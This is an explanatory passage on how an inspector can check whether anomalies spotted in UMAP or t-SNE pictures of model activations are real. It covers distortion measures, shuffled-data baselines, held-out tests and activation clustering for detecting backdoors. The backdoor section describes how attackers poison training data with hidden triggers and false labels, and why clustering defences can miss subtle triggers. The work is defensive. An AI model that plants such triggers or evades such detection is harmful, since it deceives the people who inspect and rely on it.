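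People also miss differences that a formal test can detect. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests with 443 participants, who made 7,974 judgements of plots for checking statistical models. In the main comparison, the tests detected a curved pattern in 69% of the lineups, while the observers' choices were significant in 32%. For points with uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. The tests also detected a problem in all but one of the lineups where observers detected one.

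Li and colleagues see this as an advantage of lineups, because many of the differences that only the tests detected were too small to matter for the model. This argument is less convincing for hidden triggers, which may affect only a few prompts and leave a faint trace in the picture but still cause serious harm. Li and colleagues consider a lineup unnecessary when a standard test can answer the question, since a lineup takes more work. Lineups are mainly useful for checking an impression that nobody has yet turned into a measurement.

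The reasons observers give for their choices can help an inspector decide what to examine. In the school lineups, the real data differed from the null model in the spread of the lines. Of the people who mentioned the spread, 24% had picked the real plot, compared with 13% of those who mentioned outliers. If most people who pick a UMAP picture mention the same small island, the inspector knows which prompts to examine first. If they give unrelated reasons, the result is harder to interpret, because people can pick the right plot for the wrong reason. Loy and colleagues also found that some observers misunderstood a type of plot and chose the one with the straightest line, which matched the model best, instead of the one that matched it worst.

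A correct pick is evidence that the real picture differs from the null pictures, but not that the difference is harmful. Something as ordinary as tables in the prompts could cause it.

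## Which checks on the original activations settle a flag?

People who judge a lineup see only pictures, but the inspector also has the activations and can measure whether the flagged ones are unusual. It makes sense to start with the easiest check, which takes only a few more runs of the projection software, and end with the one that uses up fresh prompts.

### Redrawing the picture

The inspector should first repeat the projection with other random seeds, other settings and random subsets of the activations. UMAP can produce the same arrangement rotated or mirrored, so the inspector should align the pictures before comparing them. Procrustes alignment shifts, turns, reflects and resizes one picture to match another as closely as possible. The mismatch that remains is the Procrustes distance.

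In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund and colleagues measured this distance for 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 UMAP runs per dataset at the default settings. The pictures were nearly the same across runs for some datasets but varied a lot for others. For the circles-3D dataset, even the number of visible clusters and outliers changed between runs. Two inspectors using the same data and settings could therefore flag different things.

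The researchers suggest combining the runs into one median picture. They align all the pictures, then place each dot at the median of its horizontal positions and the median of its vertical positions. Suppose a dot lies 5 units left of the centre in 70 of 100 runs and 5 units right in the other 30. Its average position is 2 units left, where it never appeared, but its median position is 5 units left. For circles-3D, the median picture showed the clusters that the original data contain. Across the 31 datasets, median pictures did about as well as single runs on nearly all the quality measures tested.

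An ensemble can also show which dots have unreliable positions. Nylund and colleagues drew ellipses around the dots showing how much each dot's position varied between runs. In a dataset on human activities, some dots between two fairly stable clusters had large ellipses. Someone who had flagged those dots would learn that their positions depended largely on the run. The researchers have not yet tested how well such pictures help people with particular tasks.

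A pattern that appears in every run can still be false. A new seed changes the starting positions and the random choices made during the run, but not the weights that t-SNE or UMAP calculates from the data or the forces that move the dots. If the weights or forces create a pattern, every run will show it, which is why the 1,000 UMAP runs on a Gaussian cloud all showed the same false pattern.

To expose such patterns, Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data or left out some of the points before each run. Noise levels of 1% and 5% reduced the false pattern in the Gaussian cloud without greatly affecting the quality of pictures in general. Higher levels made the pictures worse at preserving close neighbours.

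Neither kind of change is a complete test. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, which has almost no effect on t-SNE's output. A gap that t-SNE has exaggerated will therefore probably still appear after noise is added.

Leaving out points can also hide a real anomaly. Suppose an island consists of 20 prompts with a hidden trigger, and UMAP uses 15 neighbours. A random half of the data would contain about 10 of these prompts, so some of each one's neighbours would have to come from outside the island. The island might then merge with the rest of the picture, even though the trigger is real. The inspector can reduce this risk by lowering the number of neighbours in proportion, to 7 or 8 for half the data.

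### Measuring distortion around each dot

The next check compares each dot's neighbours in the picture with its activation's neighbours in the original data. Two common measures for this are trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness is low if dots that are close together in the picture have activations that are far apart. Continuity is low if activations that are close together have dots that are far apart. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) cites a 2003 paper by Kaski and colleagues for both measures.

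For n activations and k neighbours, the standard formulas are

T = 1 − A · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k), with j running over the false neighbours of i, and

C = 1 − A · Σᵢ Σⱼ (s(i, j) − k), with j running over the missing neighbours of i,

where A = 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)). A false neighbour is among the k nearest in the picture but not in the original data, and a missing neighbour is the reverse. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the nearest activation to i in the original data, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. The rank s(i, j) is the same for distances in the picture. As long as k is less than half of n, both measures lie between 0 and 1, and 1 means that there are no errors.

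To judge a single dot, the inspector can leave out the sum over i and remove n from the front of the denominator, so that A = 2 / (k(2n − 3k − 1)). Suppose there are 10,000 activations, k is 15, and 12 of a flagged dot's 15 neighbours are correct. The other three have original ranks of 20, 115 and 5,015, so their penalties are 5, 100 and 5,000. The largest possible total penalty is 149,655, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 5,105/149,655, or about 0.97. The score is this high even though one of the supposed neighbours is about halfway down the original ranking. Neighbours chosen at random would score about 0.5. The inspector should therefore compare a flagged dot with other dots in the same picture, not with a perfect score.

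Van der Hoorn and colleagues also find values like these hard to interpret, and point out that the values depend on the choice of k. It isn't obvious, for example, whether k should equal the perplexity.

Trustworthiness and continuity use only the ranks of neighbours, so they can't detect an exaggerated gap. An impostor dataset keeps the order of neighbours, so it would get the same scores as the original for the same picture.

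### Comparing the distortion with shuffled data

A score needs a standard of comparison. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, get one from shuffled data. They developed scDEED for pictures of cells, but the same steps would work for activations:

1. Shuffle each coordinate separately across all the data points.
2. Project the real and the shuffled data with the same settings, after PCA if the original analysis used it.
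3. For each point, list the half of the data closest to it in the original space, from nearest to farthest, and write down how far away each of these dots is in the picture.
4. Do the same for the half closest to it in the picture.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances, which is the point's reliability score.
6. Label a real dot "dubious" if its score is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is at least as high as the 95th.

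For example, suppose each list contains the same four dots, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the picture. If the dots are in the same order in the original data, the correlation is 1. If their order there is 3, 1, 4, 2, the correlation is 0.

The researchers applied scDEED to a published t-SNE picture of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. It labelled 4.77% of the dots dubious, and most of these were in the kind of small cluster an inspector might flag. One type of nerve cell appeared in two separate clusters, one of them dubious, although the cells in both had almost the same gene activity. Raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 joined the two clusters and reduced the share of dubious dots to 0.51%.

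However, a dubious dot can still represent something unusual, because the label means only that the dot's place in the picture is unreliable. Some of the Hydra's stinging cells also had dubious positions, and their gene activity was largely different from that of the other stinging cells.

A "trustworthy" label is weak evidence too, because it only requires the picture to preserve neighbours better than a picture of data with unrelated coordinates would. The label also depends on how many neighbours scDEED considers. When the researchers used the closest 5% of the data instead of the closest half, scDEED labelled almost all the Hydra dots trustworthy, including several clusters it had previously labelled dubious. In a UMAP picture of lung cells, about 46% of the dots received neither label.

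A competing method, EMBEDR, rated most of the Hydra dots as dubious. Xia, Lee and Li reject this result partly because it would make the published picture meaningless, which assumes that the picture was meaningful. Their comparisons of gene activity are better evidence for their method.

### Finding the stage that caused a gap

If a picture is distorted, the inspector may want to know whether the neighbour weights or the arrangement of the dots caused it. Van der Hoorn and colleagues check the weights before any picture is made. They treat activations as points in a graph, link each pair of neighbours, and need a label for the group each point should belong to.

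The precision of a point is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall is

R = L / (L + αM + (1 − α)U),

where L is the number of points with the same label that it links to directly and M is the number that it doesn't link to directly. U is the number that it can't reach even through a chain of links between points with that label. The user chooses α between 0 and 1, depending on how tightly connected a group should be.

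Suppose a point belongs to a group of 50. It has links to 12 other members with a total weight of 6, and links to three outside points with a total weight of 2. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. If α is 1, its recall is 12/49, or about 0.24, because it has no direct link to the other 37 members. If α is 0 and chains of links connect it to the whole group, its recall is 1.

The researchers tried this on 19,029 nerve fibres from eight bundles in a brain. In one UMAP picture, another bundle seemed to cut a small bundle in two. But with α = 0, the small bundle's recall was very high, so its members were all connected in the graph. UMAP had created the split while arranging the dots, and a second run with the same settings drew the bundle in one piece. The precision scores showed that some fibres in the two bundles really were similar, so the bundles belonged close together.

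An inspector usually has no labels for an unexplained anomaly but could label the dots "island" and "other". Low precision would then mean the island has strong links to the rest of the data, despite the gap in the picture. Low recall at α = 0 would mean it consists of several unconnected pieces. High values for both would not show that the island is far from everything else, because the graph doesn't contain that information.

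### Measuring the flagged group in the original space

The inspector has to use the original distances to find out how far a group is from the other activations. Suppose a UMAP picture of 10,000 activations contains an island of 40 dots. The activations behind the island are on average 60 units from each other and 66 from the other activations. The silhouette score of a typical member is (66 − 60)/66, or about 0.09. If the corresponding distances in the picture are 1 and 8, its score there is 0.88. The group exists, but it is much less distinct than it looks in the picture.

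A silhouette score can't settle the flag by itself. Noise in thousands of coordinates can push a real group's score close to zero. And if the 40 prompts were near-copies only 1 unit apart, their score would be 65/66, or 0.98, even if their content was ordinary.

The inspector should therefore also measure how far the flagged activations are from ordinary ones. With a reference sample of 2,000 ordinary activations, this takes three steps:

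1. For each reference activation, find the distance to the nearest other reference activation.
2. For each flagged activation, find the distance to the nearest reference activation. Ignore the other flagged ones, so that near-copies can't make each other look ordinary.
3. Calculate what percentage of the distances from step 1 are smaller than the distance from step 2.

Suppose a typical member of the island is 52 units from its nearest reference activation, and 1,400 of the 2,000 distances in the reference sample are smaller. That puts the member at the 70th percentile, so 30% of ordinary activations are at least as isolated. The claim that the island is far from everything else would be wrong.

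If only two reference activations were at least as isolated as a flagged one, its p-value would be (1 + 2)/2,001, or 0.15%. That would be strong evidence if the inspector had chosen this activation in advance. But among 10,000 ordinary activations, about 15 would be at least this isolated, and the inspector may have picked one of them because it stood out.

The result also depends on how the inspector measures distance. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the four reference activations are (100, 0), (200, 1), (300, 0) and (400, 1). The flagged activation is (210, 8). The table shows how far each of these five activations is from its nearest neighbour in the reference sample.

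| Measure | Flagged activation | Reference activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 12.2 | 100 |
| Distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | 14.0 | 1.8 |
| Angle between activations | 1.9° | 0° to 0.14° |

By ordinary distance, the flagged activation is the least isolated of the five, because the first coordinate varies so much that the unusual value of 8 in the second barely affects the distance. After the coordinates are divided by the standard deviations (111.8 and 0.5), it is by far the most isolated.

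The standard deviations should come from the reference sample alone. In the earlier example, ten first tokens have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate. Including them raises that coordinate's standard deviation from 1 to about 253, and dividing by 253 would shrink the difference from 8,000 units to about 32.

Angle-based measures such as cosine similarity ignore length. An activation at (4,000, 10) points in the same direction as one at (400, 1), although the two are about 3,600 units apart. Such measures would therefore miss an activation whose only unusual feature is its length. No measure is right for every anomaly, so the inspector should choose one before seeing the results, or report all those tried.

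### Testing a group on the data that suggested it

An inspector who finds a group in a picture and then uses the same data to test whether it differs from the rest is double dipping, which makes the p-values too small.

Suppose 100 activations vary along one direction and follow a single Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The inspector splits them at the middle and compares the two halves with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The averages differ by about 1.6, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.6. This gives a t-value of about 13 and a p-value far below one in a billion, although the data contain no groups. The t-test assumes that the groups were formed without reference to the values, but the inspector formed them by separating low values from high ones.

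Choosing a group by eye has the same effect. Someone who circles an island selects activations that happen to be similar to one another, then counts that similarity as evidence in a later test.

Cashman and colleagues use the term for running a statistical test on data that a projection has already distorted. They found that several of the 71 papers they reviewed did this, for example by running t-tests on the output of PCA. They call the error rampant but don't say how many papers made it, so their review shows that it occurs in published work but not how common it is. They also didn't count the researchers who chose a group by eye and then tested it on the same data.

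The remedy is to find the group in one half of the data and use the other half to test a prediction about it that could turn out to be wrong. Repeating the t-test on the second half would not work, because cutting another 100 Gaussian values in the middle would again give averages that differ by about 1.6.

Suppose the inspector has 200 suspicious prompts and 200 matching ordinary ones, and puts half of each aside without looking at them. A picture of the remaining 200 shows an island of 12 suspicious prompts. The inspector averages their activations and writes down the rule that any activation within 50 units of this average belongs to the island. The rule has to use the original activations because t-SNE has no fixed formula for placing new points, and projecting all the prompts together would let the prompts set aside influence the picture.

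The inspector then predicts that the rule will select more suspicious prompts than ordinary ones from those set aside, and applies it to them. If it selects nine of the 100 suspicious prompts and one of the 100 ordinary ones, the p-value is about 0.9%. This is the probability that at least nine of ten prompts drawn at random from the 200 would be suspicious. If it selects three suspicious prompts and two ordinary ones, the p-value is 50%, and the test does not confirm the flag.

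Near-copies have to stay in the same half, and so do tokens from the same prompt. If 20 near-copies were split evenly, the rule would easily find the 10 in the second half, and the test would seem to confirm the flag. Splitting also leaves fewer examples of a rare anomaly. If only five prompts contain a trigger, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five end up in the same half, and otherwise the second half has at most four for the rule to find. A single strange activation can't be split, so the inspector would have to collect more prompts like the one that produced it.

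### Activation clustering

Researchers who look for backdoors have run into many of these problems. Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding training examples that have a hidden trigger and a false label. For instance, they might add pictures of stop signs with stickers and label them as speed limit signs.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried to find such examples. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, grouped them by label and reduced them to 10 dimensions. They then split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of compact groups.

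When the researchers poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits, splitting the activations into two groups separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. Splitting the raw images was only 58.6% accurate. The method also worked when the researchers combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, where k-means could have separated the digits instead of the poison.

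But k-means always produces two groups, even if a class contains no poison, so the existence of two groups proves nothing. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to tell whether one of them was poisoned:

- **Size.** Poisoned images should form a small group, while a clean class should split more evenly. With 15% poison, the split was usually 85 to 15. Clean classes often split close to 50 to 50, but some split 70 to 30.
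- **Silhouette score.** A poisoned class should have a higher score because it really consists of two groups. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, while eight of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.13. The researchers suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Retraining.** The researchers trained a new network without the suspicious group and had it classify that group. A network that has never seen the false labels should recognise a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

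For one class of traffic signs, only retraining detected the poison. With 30% poison, the class split 71 to 29, close to the split in the most uneven clean classes. Its silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without poison. But the retrained network assigned 99% of the removed images to their original classes and 1% to their false label. Chen and colleagues concluded that retraining was the best of the three checks. It also provides the strongest evidence, because it tests an explanation of the group with a result that the clusters don't determine.

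Later results for activation clustering were less favorable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared the silhouette scores of sets of clean images with those of sets that also contained images with backdoor triggers. The scores overlapped, so no threshold could have separated the two, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. However, the researchers obtained these backdoors from their own detectors, whereas Chen and colleagues had designed their method for poisoned training data.

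*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes another weakness of defences that use clustering. If the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a small photograph, the activations of poisoned and clean images may not be clearly separated, so an inspector might see no second group and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A clean class can also contain two distinct groups. In the network that Rauber and colleagues studied, activation clustering would probably have split each class into light and dark digits and given the split a fairly high silhouette score. At the suggested threshold, it could therefore have falsely flagged every class. Chen and colleagues recommend using trusted clean data, if available, to find out what scores are normal.

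### A checking procedure

An inspector who has flagged part of a picture can work through the checks in this order:

1. **Put some prompts aside** before making any more pictures, and keep near-copies together.
2. **Redraw the picture** with other seeds, settings and subsets. If the pattern usually disappears, the original picture is poor evidence of an anomaly. If it always returns, it may still come from the projection method.
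3. **Measure the distortion** around the flagged dots. Low trustworthiness means that the group may combine unrelated activations. Low continuity means that some of their real neighbours are elsewhere in the picture, so a gap may be a tear.
4. **Measure the original distances** and compare them with a matched reference sample. If the flagged activations are no more isolated than many ordinary ones, the picture has exaggerated how unusual their position is. If they are much more isolated, the inspector should look for ordinary causes such as token position or format.
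5. **Write down a rule** and test it on the prompts that were put aside. If it fails, the pattern may have been a coincidence, or there may have been too few prompts to detect a real difference.

If the inspector can't turn the impression into a rule or a measurement, a blind lineup can take the place of the last step.

Even if a flag fails these checks, the network may still have a real anomaly. The checks apply only to what the inspector noticed, and a real anomaly may appear among ordinary dots in the picture. Step 4 doesn't need a picture, so the inspector can also run it on all 10,000 activations. With 2,000 reference activations, about five of the 10,000 would be more isolated than every reference activation by chance if all 10,000 were ordinary. If 50 were that isolated, the inspector would have a reason to examine them, even if none stood out in the picture.
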